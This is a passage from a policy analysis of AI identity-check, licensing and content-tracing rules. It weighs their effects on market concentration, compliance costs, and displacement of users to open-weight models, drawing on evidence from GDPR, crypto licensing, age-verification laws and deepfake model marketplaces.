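$$40^2 + 25^2 + 15^2 + 10^2 + 5^2 + 5^2 = 2{,}600$$

Suppose the two smallest firms, which together have a tenth of the customers, can't afford to comply with a new rule and close. If their customers spread over the other four in proportion to size, the shares become about 44.4, 27.8, 16.7 and 11.1%, and the index rises by about a fifth, to about 3,150.

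The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Under these guidelines, regulators presume that a merger adding more than 100 points in such a market is harmful. The rule in the example adds about 550 points, but no competition authority has to approve it.

The result also depends on where the customers go. The index reaches 3,450 if they all move to the market leader, but only 2,850 if they all move to the smallest remaining company. Neither figure accounts for companies that would have started without the rule.

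### Fixed costs and costs per user

Suppose complying with the rules costs $2 million a year, whatever the provider's size. That is 20% of revenue for a firm that takes in $10 million and 0.2% for one that takes in $1 billion. If both had a 15% profit margin before the rules, the small firm now makes a loss, while the large firm's margin falls to 14.8%.

Not every cost is fixed, though, and a provider can buy some of the work from specialists:

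| Duty | Costs that barely depend on size | Costs that grow with use | What buying it in changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Connecting the checking software, handling appeals, protecting records | A fee per check | The fee replaces most of the development work |
| Logging | Designing secure storage, staff who answer police and courts | Storage space | Cloud storage is cheap, but the staff remain |
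| Marking | Developing and testing a watermark and its detector | A little computing per file | Free software can add signed notes, and a ready-made watermark saves most of the research |
| Licensing | Application, lawyers, safety tests, audits, the wait for an answer | Very little | Consultants can prepare the papers, but the company still pays and waits |

Verification is the easiest cost to express per user. Stripe, a payment company, has offered to check an ID and a selfie for $1.50. At that price, a provider with 50,000 customers would pay $75,000 and wouldn't have to build its own verification system. An identity rule would therefore burden small firms less than the $2 million example suggests.

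Free users raise the cost of verification per paying customer. Suppose a paying customer brings in $200 a year and the service has 20 free users for each paying one. Verifying all 21 at $1.50 each costs $31.50, or about 16% of the revenue from that paying customer in the first year. Many providers would respond by closing the free version, through which newcomers usually find their first customers.

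The cost of getting a licence is the hardest to share, because much of it comes from waiting. A start-up that spends $200,000 a month on salaries and computers and waits a year for permission will spend $2.4 million before it sells anything. An established firm with one licensed product can use the revenue from that product to cover its expenses while it waits for the next licence.

### Companies that already know their users

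Some companies can avoid most of the cost of verifying users because they have already identified them for another purpose. Apple and Google have payment cards on file for many app store customers. Payment companies must by law check their customers' identities. WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, has its users' registered mobile numbers, and its owner Tencent also offers a chatbot.

If a company that has already verified its users adds an AI assistant, those users can start immediately, while a new company must first ask each customer for identification, such as a passport. If a fifth of the people it asks give up, it loses a fifth of its potential customers to a step that its rival doesn't need. This is a barrier to entry even by Stigler's strict definition, which counts only costs that new firms bear and existing firms don't.

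A large company doesn't have this advantage if its users are unverified. An AI company with 500 million unverified users would pay $750 million to check them all at $1.50 each, so a general identity rule could hurt a large chatbot company while helping Google. A government can shrink the advantage by making a cheap check available to every provider. In China, where mobile numbers are tied to identity documents, any provider can check a user by texting a code to their registered number. The same identity rule would probably burden a small provider more in a country without that link.

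Reaching users also does not ensure that they use a product much. According to CNNIC's *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), a survey by China's official internet information centre, 41.4% of the country's generative AI users had used an assistant built into their phone or other mobile device. But users spent an average of only 5.7 minutes a month with the phone makers' assistants, compared with 143.2 minutes with the separate apps of internet and AI companies.

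### What Europe's data protection law did to small firms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became enforceable on 25 May 2018, gave companies of every size new duties and exposed them to large fines. Although it requires no licence, it offers a test of how such duties affect competition.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside companies that websites use for services such as advertising, visitor statistics and hosting. Throughout 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites through a connection that appeared to be in France and recorded which suppliers each site loaded. One week after the GDPR enforcement deadline in May, sites were using 15% fewer suppliers, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of supplier concentration had risen from 146 to 171.

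| Type of supplier | HHI before the deadline | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 146 | +17% | +1% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25% | +6% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +4% | −4% |
| Privacy compliance | 3,925 | +5% | +57% |

When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Excluding Google's and Facebook's suppliers, the concentration index would have fallen slightly, from 46 to 43.

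Websites themselves caused the rise in concentration by choosing well-known suppliers, perhaps because these seemed legally safer. The evidence is against the theory that users caused it by agreeing to share data with famous companies and refusing unknown ones, because concentration rose by the same 25 points on sites with and without consent software. App developers could likewise favor well-known AI providers if the law made them answer for the provider they chose.

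The effect on the market as a whole had disappeared by the end of the year. This is the most reassuring result in this literature, but it is hard to interpret because websites had been adding suppliers for years, so ordinary growth could hide a lasting loss. Regulators also imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying about enforcement. Johnson and colleagues emphasize the one-week figures for these reasons. They measured only market shares, so they can't tell whether prices rose.

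The only large, lasting change was among companies that sold privacy compliance products. Use of these products more than doubled, and by the end of 2018 the two largest companies had 92% of that small market, up from 83%. The market for identity checks could become similarly concentrated, since a nervous provider will want a checker that regulators already know. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used Persona. A few large checkers would offer small AI providers low prices per check, but each would also hold a very large collection of ID documents.

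*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found much heavier losses, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

Their model explains why a fixed cost can destroy good products along with bad ones:

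1. Before building an app, a developer guesses how much it will earn. The guess is the true figure plus an error that may be large.
2. The developer builds the app if the guess exceeds the cost of development.
3. The law raises the cost and lowers the revenue, because it limits targeted advertising. Fewer guesses now exceed the cost.
4. Since guesses are poor, some of the abandoned apps would have been hits.

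The owner of an existing app knows its revenue and can compare it with the cost of adapting the app. Unprofitable apps therefore leave the market all at once when the law takes effect.

The data fit the fourth step. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall. If developers had been good at predicting success, the law would mostly have kept out apps that few people wanted. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the law will reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third.

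According to a 2022 critique from the University of Oxford, the study by Janßen and colleagues has no control group and probably overstates how many apps the GDPR removed. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that apps outside the law's reach are hard to find, since it covers any app with European users. Google also removes low-quality apps for its own reasons, and a purge in the same months would look like an effect of the law.

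Their survey of 650 German app developers avoids that problem. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided against launching an app they had already built. These answers support the direction of the result but do not confirm its size. The survey also leaves out developers who had given up altogether.

### What licences did to crypto firms

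Crypto businesses offer a closer comparison, because governments there did introduce licences, and did so partly to make firms identify their customers.

New York was the first US state to create a licence specifically for cryptocurrency businesses. Its financial regulator issued the rule, known as the BitLicense, in June 2015 and gave existing firms until August to apply. About ten firms, including the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex, announced that they were leaving the state. The application fee was $5,000, but another exchange, Bitstamp, put the full cost of applying at about $100,000, including lawyers and staff time. By January 2017 the regulator had granted only three licences.

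In 2020 New York added a conditional licence for virtual-currency newcomers that work with a licensed firm. PayPal, which already had more than 300 million accounts, was the first company to get one. Economists would like to know how many start-ups never tried to enter New York, but lists of firms that left don't include them.

Under the European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), firms that had operated under national rules had until 1 July 2026 to get a licence. Shortly before the deadline, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), told firms without a licence to wind down their European business in an orderly way.

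Only 281 of 1,343 crypto service providers had a licence when the MiCA deadline passed, according to *EU VASPs After MiCA* by TRM Labs, which sells crypto-tracking software. The other 1,062 had to close, restructure or hand their customers to a licensed firm. Ecovis' *MiCA Transitional Period Has Ended* counts 244 licences on the same date.

The loss looks much smaller when measured by market access or trading volume instead of the number of firms. Coincub (2026), a crypto research company, compared 183 firms licensed by April with 3,167 earlier national registrations. A firm licensed in one EU country may serve all the others, and counting each country where each of the 183 firms had the right to operate gives 2,726, or 86% of the number of earlier registrations. The data company Kaiko, quoted by The Block, found that licensed exchanges already had about 83% of European trading volume in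 June.

| What one counts | Share that remained with licensed firms |
|---|---|
| Earlier national registrations (Coincub) | 6% |
| Service providers at the deadline (TRM Labs) | 21% |
| Combinations of firm and country (Coincub) | 86% |
| Trading volume (Kaiko) | 83% |

Trading volume is the best guide to what customers lost, and it suggests that most of them lost little. Coincub's 86% figure is weaker evidence, because a firm with the right to operate in Malta may have no customers there.

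The number of firms also fell for reasons other than the price of a licence. More than 1,400 of the registered firms were in Poland, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Poland had issued no licences by the deadline because its president had rejected the necessary law three times. Greece, Hungary and Romania had issued none either. Some of the firms that disappeared were tiny shell companies, according to Patrick Gruhn, a crypto executive quoted by Coin360, and licensing is arguably meant to close such companies.

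MiCA also shut out some large exchanges. Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, and Bitget were still missing from the register on 1 December, according to iProUP's *Europa moderniza su registro cripto* (2026). This makes the effect on concentration hard to predict. If the unlicensed 17% of trading had belonged to hundreds of small firms, and their customers had moved to licensed firms in proportion to those firms' market shares, the HHI would have risen by about 45%. If nearly all of it had belonged to Binance, the HHI would have risen less, and could even have fallen.

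### What compliance costs small banks

The clearest evidence on fixed compliance costs comes from banking, where researchers can compare firms of different sizes under much the same rules. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis used a 2015 survey of American community banks to compare compliance spending. Banks with under $100 million in assets spent about 8.7% of their non-interest expenses on compliance, or around $160,000 each, while banks with between $1 billion and $10 billion spent 2.9%, or around $1.8 million each.

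The large banks spent eleven times as much on compliance as the small ones, so it isn't a pure fixed cost. But the large banks had far more business to spread it over. The figures are bankers' own estimates, and bankers have a reason to exaggerate, though that should affect both groups.

In an earlier exercise, the Minneapolis Fed estimated that if a new rule forced every bank to hire two more people, about a third of the smallest banks, those with under $50 million in assets, would start to lose money. A small AI company faces the same problem with staff who answer police requests, because it has to hire a whole person even if the requests take up only a tenth of that person's time.

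### How concentrated AI services are

The market for AI services was already concentrated before any government licensed them, but the leaders' shares changed quickly. The web analytics company Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT received about 65% of visits to AI chatbot websites at the start of 2026 and Google's Gemini about 22%, compared with about 87% and 6% a year earlier.

Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of spending by businesses that build on AI models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. In 2023, OpenAI received half and Anthropic 12%. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the ranking.

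Two research firms measured market shares in China for the first half of 2025 and got very different results. IDC looked at the use of models on public cloud services and put ByteDance at 49%, Alibaba at 27% and Baidu at 17%. Frost & Sullivan looked at businesses' use of models more broadly and put Alibaba at 18%, ByteDance at 14% and DeepSeek at 10%.

The HHI for each market follows from these shares, within limits set by how the smaller firms divide the rest:

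| Market | Largest firms | Approximate HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to chatbot websites, start of 2026 (Similarweb) | ChatGPT 65%, Gemini 22% | 4,700 |
| Business spending on access to models, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,800–2,900 |
| Models on Chinese public clouds, first half of 2025 (IDC) | ByteDance 49%, Alibaba 27%, Baidu 17% | 3,450 |
| Chinese businesses' use of models, first half of 2025 (Frost & Sullivan) | Alibaba 18%, ByteDance 14%, DeepSeek 10% | 600–1,200 |

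The first three markets are far above the American threshold for high concentration, and the fourth is well below it. Whether a licence would "concentrate the market" can therefore depend on which market one means. All four estimates are also many months old, in an industry where Anthropic's share more than tripled in two years. A licence that slowed challengers would do the most harm in a market like this, where the leader's position isn't yet secure.

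China had 748 filed services by the end of 2025, which shows that many companies can get through the filing process, but not that they take customers from the leaders. On IDC's figures, the HHI was over 3,400, compared with about 13 if the 748 services had been equal in size.

Many of the filed models are also adapted from others. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reports that companies developed 92 of the city's 201 filed models independently and adapted the other 109 from models already on the list. If the rest of China resembles Beijing, about 340 of the 748 models nationwide were developed independently, which is still a large number. Eighty of Beijing's models serve a single field such as education or manufacturing, where a small firm may compete well without appearing in national market share figures.

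China's filing system seems to leave plenty of room for newcomers that adapt a model or serve one industry. The published lists can't show whether the system makes it harder for a newcomer to challenge ByteDance, because they include only the companies that got through.

### Do the leading companies want licences to keep rivals out?

Stigler also proposed the best-known economic theory of what is now called regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it regulates. In 1971 he argued that industries often acquire their own regulation, because a few firms with a lot at stake will lobby harder than millions of customers who each have little. He listed control over the entry of rivals among the main benefits an industry seeks from the state.

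Critics saw an attempt to limit competition in May 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate to require licences for AI and Microsoft followed with a blueprint that also proposed them. Less than two weeks before Altman's testimony, a leaked memo by a Google engineer had argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting advantage over freely available models. A licensing requirement could protect a company without such an advantage from competitors.

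A few weeks later, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the broader case against licensing. They argued that it would fail to keep capable models from bad actors, because training such models gets cheaper every year, and that it would concentrate the market. They worried about the effect of concentration on safety as well as prices. If a few models underlie thousands of products, one security flaw or one bad judgement about what users may say affects all of them.

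The public record doesn't settle what the companies intended, because a firm that sincerely feared its own technology would have asked for much the same rules. Altman also told the senators not to hold back start-ups or open-source developers, and two years later he told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Someone who believes in regulatory capture could reply that by 2025 OpenAI had more to lose from delay than to gain from protection. That is possible, but capture doesn't explain much if it fits both OpenAI's request for licences and its later opposition to them.

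Later research suggests that regulatory capture may more often weaken rules than tighten them. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study, and the experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda by deciding which problems officials consider. For identity checks, the result could be a law that looks strict but lets each company decide whom to verify.

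Crypto licences show why a rule's effects matter more than anyone's motives. New York's licence suited Coinbase but drove out Kraken, though both were established exchanges. The EU's crypto regulation, MiCA, left out the world's largest exchange. Size helps a company pay for an application, but it doesn't guarantee approval.

### Three defences of licensing

Supporters of licensing respond to concerns about entry barriers partly by proposing to exempt small firms. Under Microsoft's blueprint and the US framework of 2026, most start-ups would never need permission. A tracing law couldn't exempt as many firms, because it would also have to cover cheap voice generators.

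Growing past a threshold is also costly. Suppose a firm earns a 10% profit on its revenue and must spend $2 million a year on compliance once that revenue reaches $50 million. Its profit then drops from $5 million to $3 million, and it needs another $20 million in sales to recover the difference. Some firms will stop growing just below the threshold or sell themselves to a larger company. Duties that increase in stages would reduce this effect.

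Another defence is that computing power is a much larger barrier than any licence. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most advanced models had more than doubled every year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Spending $2 million on compliance would add 0.2% to a $1 billion training cost.

But this holds only for companies that train such models. A firm that adapts an open-weight model or builds a small voice generator may spend less on computing than on a lawyer to prepare its application. A tracing law would therefore put the heaviest relative burden on these firms.

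A few large providers are easier to supervise than a thousand small ones. If there are only six, an inspector can get to know each one well, and police trying to trace an unlabelled clip need to send only six requests. Large firms can also afford staff to answer such requests quickly. These advantages for tracing are the strongest reason someone might accept a more concentrated market.

The drawback is that the regulator may find it hard to penalise one of the six for breaking the rules. When Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers in June 2026, those customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. If one company served most of the country's hospitals, banks and government offices, officials would hesitate to suspend its licence, and the company would know they were reluctant.

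## Users who move to open models

A regulator can only trace people who use the approved providers, however well it supervises those providers. Someone who doesn't want to show a passport can use a service that doesn't ask for one, or run an open-weight model themselves. Economists call this displacement, and the biggest uncertainty about identity rules is probably how much of it they would cause.

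### Three places to go

| | Unregistered foreign service | Rented server | Home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Nothing, or a small subscription | A few dollars for several hours | Little more than electricity, for someone who owns a good graphics card, and roughly $1,000 or more for someone who doesn't |
| Skill | None | Installing software from a guide | The same, plus fixing whatever goes wrong |
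| Quality | Often close to an approved service | The best open-weight models | Smaller open-weight models |
| Who might still identify the user | The service, or whoever took the payment | The cloud company, which knows who paid but doesn't normally see the prompts | Nobody |

The foreign service is the easiest choice and probably the one most people would make. It may also be bad for the user, because an operator that ignores the law on identity checks may also ignore the law on keeping customers' data safe.

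Running a model at home takes less equipment than it used to. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examines what people need to make an image generator produce pictures of a particular person. The usual method is a LoRA, a small add-on file that adjusts an existing model. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes.

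People who lack the skill to adapt open models can pay someone who has it. The model-sharing site Civitai lets users post paid requests, called bounties. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines 4,847 bounties from the feature's first 14 months. Requesters awarded the money in 84% of cases, and most requests were for add-ons or other tools, which buyers could reuse.

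### How far behind open models are

Moving also means giving up some quality, at least for text. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight language models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on its general index. Other measurements vary with the test:

- yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, though the best closed model by then was well ahead of both.
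- *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private figure may be the better guide.
- The UK's AI Security Institute measured hacking skills. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open models were four to seven months behind this summer, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.
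- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, and about seven for a test of visual reasoning in September.

These figures are for the largest open models, which need a rented server or a very expensive computer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year of their release.

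Lower prices give users a reason to move to open models. AISI tested models on a long simulated attack on a company network. At the developers' own prices, a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

These measurements don't cover image, voice or video generators, for which there is only indirect evidence. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of add-ons that imitate real people jumped in August 2024, when the open image model Flux came out. For voices, the company Resemble AI reported in 2025 that about 64% of listeners in a blind test preferred its open model Chatterbox to ElevenLabs, though the company chose which test to publicise. For video, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) say in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that a small fraction of the sexual deepfakes they came across looked entirely real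 to them.

Open models' lag behind closed ones hardly matters for faked clips. The Biden robocall fooled people in January 2024, and a voice generator only as good as ElevenLabs was then could do it again. A person who leaves a verified service to fake a politician's voice may therefore lose nothing he needs. The lag matters for tasks that require the best model, such as breaking into a well-defended network.

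### When moving makes things worse

To take invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people in a country misuse AI services, and each does one unit of harm a year. The country then introduces identity checks. In response, 200 people stop, 300 stay but do half as much harm because they are more careful, and 500 move to open models.

Before the rule, total harm was 1,000 units. Afterwards it is 150 from those who stayed, plus 500 times whatever each mover now does. If *m* is the harm per mover, the total falls only if

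$$150 + 500m < 1{,}000, \quad\text{that is,}\quad m < 1.7$$

So the rule reduces harm unless moving makes people at least 1.7 times as harmful as they were. That sounds like a comfortable margin, but it depends on who moves:

| Change to the example | Movers' harm must stay below |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 times |
| 500 stop, 300 stay and only 200 move | 4.25 times |
| 100 stop, 200 stay and 700 move | 1.3 times |
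| Those who stay do as much harm as before | 1.4 times |
| The 500 movers did 80% of the harm to begin with, and the others 10% per group | 1.2 times |

The last row matters most because it drops the original example's assumption that all misusers are equally harmful. A full-time fraudster has more reason to move to an open model than someone who once made a nasty picture of a teacher. If the heaviest misusers leave first, the margin nearly disappears, even though the same number of people move.

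Users who move to open models could do more harm than before, because a model run at home has no provider to refuse requests, ban them or call the police, and they can train it on photographs of a victim. But they might also do less harm, because the software is inconvenient, some people will give up partway through the switch, and a lower-quality model may produce less convincing fraud.

The calculation also leaves out two drawbacks. When a misuser leaves an ordinary service, police lose the IP address and payment details that might have led to him without any ID check. The 1,000 also excludes lawful users who move.

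### What age checks did to searches

The best measurement of this kind of displacement comes from pornography websites. In January 2023, US states began requiring these sites to check that visitors were adults. Of the two largest sites, Pornhub complied or withdrew from those states, while XVideos, which is based in the Czech Republic, carried on as before.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, compared the two. They registered their predictions and method in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives a striking result. For each state with a law, they used Google searches in states without one to estimate what people would have searched for if nothing had changed. They then compared the estimate with the actual searches over the next three months:

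| Search term | Change after three months |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| porn | +4.3% |

The first two figures don't cancel out, because Pornhub started with about three times as many searches as XVideos. For every 153 searches Pornhub lost, XVideos gained about 48, so about a third of the lost searches went to XVideos. Lang and colleagues conclude that the laws probably reduced searches for pornography overall, by about two-thirds as much as Pornhub's loss alone would suggest.

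The result is robust, at least for Pornhub and XVideos. Lang and colleagues repeated the analysis in 800 ways for each search term, and the direction of the change was the same in at least 98% of the analyses for those two sites and 81% for VPNs. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), gives the same three-month figures.

It is less clear what the study measures, because Pornhub blocked all visitors in nearly every state covered. Most of the data therefore show how people react when a site closes. The exception was Louisiana, where visitors could prove their age through a system that told the site only that they were over 18. Searches for Pornhub still fell there by about as many points on Google's scale as elsewhere. One state is limited evidence, but it suggests that an age check that protects privacy can drive away nearly as many people as blocking the site.

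Search data have other limits:

- They count searches, not visits. The two moved closely together over five years (the correlations were 0.81 and 0.84), but people who type in an address or use a bookmark don't appear.
- The two sites have only about 40% of the market, so searches that moved to smaller sites are missing.
- Someone who uses a VPN seems to be in another state, and so looks like someone who stopped.
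- Google doesn't show anyone's age. The laws were meant to stop children, and nobody can tell from these figures whether children or adults changed their habits.

The first three mean that a third is more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate of how much moved.

Britain began to require age checks on 25 July 2025. Within two weeks, visits from Britain to Pornhub and XVideos had each fallen by 47%, according to the analytics company Similarweb, because both sites were checking ages there. The regulator Ofcom reported that daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before the change to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. So the largest foreign sites can be made to comply, and about two-thirds of the increase in VPN use disappeared within a few months. Similarweb's figures may overstate the fall in visits, though, because a British visitor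 whose VPN connection runs through the Netherlands counts as Dutch.

Verification should drive fewer users away from AI services than from pornography sites. Pornography sites are much alike, but someone who switches from ChatGPT to a model run at home notices the drop in quality every day. That drop is less of a deterrent to someone making a fake, who needs only one good clip.

### Models made to imitate real people

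Many of the people an identity rule would aim at already use downloadable models. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", which had been downloaded almost 15 million times by the end of 2024. Some of the people imitated weren't famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of about 2,000 such models the researchers examined in detail, 96% imitated women.

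Not all of this is pornographic, and download counts don't measure how many pictures people make. Nobody can count the pictures, because people make them on their own computers.

Most open models serve purposes other than sexual content. On Hugging Face, models whose names advertised it accounted for about 9% of monthly downloads of the Stable Diffusion variants studied and about 13% of the Flux ones. On Civitai, which has a different audience, models of real people made up 21% of Flux downloads. Ghosh and colleagues rated 43% of the paid requests there as adult, and 323 of the 4,847 requests were for a real person. For text, a 2025 analysis by OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models, found that role-play made up about half of the text its customers exchanged with open models. Much of that is presumably fiction that closed models would refuse to write or would write badly.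 The analysis covers only hosted models, so it also leaves out models run on home computers.

In April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people from earning money from pictures of real people and made those pictures harder to find (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). A month later it banned models of real people altogether, citing new laws as well as the payment companies (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

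*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) traced 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for purposes that the main sharing sites forbid or restrict. The models started moving the day after Civitai's April announcement, when a large batch appeared on CivArchive, a site that collects links to models from elsewhere and publishes no content rules. About 12% of the models remained available through CivArchive after their original hosts had banned them. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai hardly changed at first, with 451 in April and 446 in May.

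After the May ban, users organised on the chat platform Discord to save what they could, and uploaded more than 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Others moved their models to a rival site, Tensor.Art, which also restricted them in July, again because of payment companies (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

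Whether the ban worked depends on what one compares. Five thousand models is a lot, but it's only about one in seven of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Wang and colleagues, whose data run to May 2026, found 935 models of real people on eight sites. The two studies' counts aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues searched by keyword and Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's own tag. Still, a gap that wide would be surprising if nearly all the models had moved elsewhere. Neither study can show how many people had already saved the files.

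### How people reacted to ID checks in 2026

No comparable figures exist for identity checks on AI services. The Chinese site Huxiu reported that when ChatGPT and Claude users in China heard about the checks in June, some commented that they might as well switch to local models. Huxiu also mentioned a small local model as one option, but warned that it would be less capable.

The small number of Korean "cyber exiles" is a reason to discount users' talk of moving to open models. The checks also reach only some users so far. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor can ignore the request to verify their age and use the restricted version, which for many people will be less trouble than installing an open model.

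### Do the worst users leave first?

Critics of identity checks argue that the rule catches people who weren't hiding, while those who were move to open models. A 2025 paper from the Phoenix Center, an American think tank, makes the same argument about age checks. It says minors are "especially adept" with VPNs, so the laws may hinder adults more than the children they are meant for. The heaviest users are too committed to stop because a website checks their identity. Ghosh and colleagues found that a fifth of requesters posted about half of all bounties, and that requests for real people were even more concentrated. Hawkins and colleagues traced 975 of the celebrity models to a single account.

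Kamachee and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same market. They argue that small obstacles prevent a lot of harm, even if determined people get past them, and they compare two image generators released in 2022. OpenAI filtered the training data for DALL·E 2, released it in April as a closed service and suspended suspicious accounts. Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of it for fake sexual images of particular people. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August, with a filter that users could switch off. Even then, people mostly made fakes of celebrities until easier tools, some of which needed only three to five photographs of the target, brought in many more users.

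They also find that the supply comes from a few sources. Alibaba's Wan 2.x, a family of open models, accounted for 94% of the adult videos in their searches of Civitai. It also accounted for 91% of the other videos, so it seems to be popular rather than specially suited to pornography. Developers could remove explicit material from the training data before they publish a model, and sharing sites could look for abusive models without waiting for complaints.

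CivArchive partly supports this idea. It has no rules to enforce, but many of the files it points to are on Hugging Face, a large company with a content policy. Wang and colleagues found that only 424 accounts had uploaded the 3,820 files they checked, and Hugging Face could remove those files quickly. Alibaba is a harder case because American and European regulators have little say over what a Chinese company publishes.

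Both readings can be right about different people. A schoolboy who wants a fake nude of a classmate is unlikely to install an open model, so what matters is whether a simple website will make the image for him. Governments can go after such websites, as the EU has with its ban on "nudification" apps. A criminal gang will hire someone who can install a model. The important question for an identity rule is therefore how much of the harm comes from each group, and nobody has measured that.

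Not all of the most dangerous users have left closed models, apparently, so providers still see some of them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria plan attacks with AI, mostly with closed models, despite having every reason to avoid companies that log their requests. These users may never have had a good enough reason to leave, and an ID check might be one.

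### The pressure to restrict open models

If people do move to open models, a government that relies on tracing will be tempted to restrict those models. Age checks have already prompted similar ideas. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) describes lawmakers in some places discussing a ban on VPNs, which many companies' staff need to connect to work. A Californian proposal for age rules in operating systems would also cover free ones such as Linux, which anyone can modify. The paper warns that the next step might be to stop people from installing open-source software at all. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on publishing model weights, or on running them without permission.

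Such a ban would do little about faked clips, because people have already downloaded models that can clone a voice or a face. To enforce it against people at home, the state would have to inspect their computers.

The burden would fall on everyone else who uses open models. AISI lists some of the benefits of these models. A hospital can run one on its own machines, so patients' records never leave the building. A company can build on one without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Open models also hold down prices and give small firms models they can adapt, which matters in a market where a few companies have most of the customers.

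The case for restrictions is strongest for hacking, because the lag between closed and open models lets defenders use the best models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get anything as good. AISI's figures suggest that this head start is shrinking, and an open model can't be recalled once it is released. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

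Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk", Semafor reports, though he wants safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed. Anthropic sells only closed models, so stricter rules for open ones would help it. The American framework, by contrast, exempts American open-weight models. A government could instead test the few models with dangerous hacking capabilities before their developers publish the weights, and leave the rest alone, including voice generators.

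## Designs that collect less or cover fewer people

How much a rule harms privacy, competition and lawful users of open models depends on how much data it makes providers collect and how many people and companies it covers. A law can require less data or cover fewer people and companies and still leave investigators some way to trace a faked clip to its maker.

### Marks that name only the provider

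The lightest design has no identity check:

1. The provider puts its own name and a fresh reference number in the mark on each file.
2. It keeps a table that matches each number to an account.
3. Anyone who finds the file can read which company to ask. Only the company can look up the number, and it does so only under a court order.

The provider doesn't have to store prompts or files, so the table reveals far less than a full log. But the table is useless once someone strips the mark. To cover that case, the provider would also have to store a fingerprint of each file, a short code that stays nearly the same when somebody compresses or trims the file.

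The EU's AI Act requires part of this design by making providers mark AI-generated output. The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. A provider that still doesn't mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). But the mark need not name the provider, and the marking duty doesn't require providers to keep a table of accounts.

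Police would get whatever the account contains, such as an e-mail address, a card payment or an IP address. With the invented figures used earlier, the law would reach about 21% of careless misusers, compared with 31% with identity checks. But nobody would have to upload a passport, small providers could comply cheaply, and honest users would have little reason to leave.

Legislators would still have to decide how long providers keep the table. A candidate will hear of a fake within days, so three months would be enough for her. A woman who finds fake sexual images of herself a year after someone made them would need providers to keep the table for at least that long, which would mean keeping everyone else's records longer too.

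### Identity escrow

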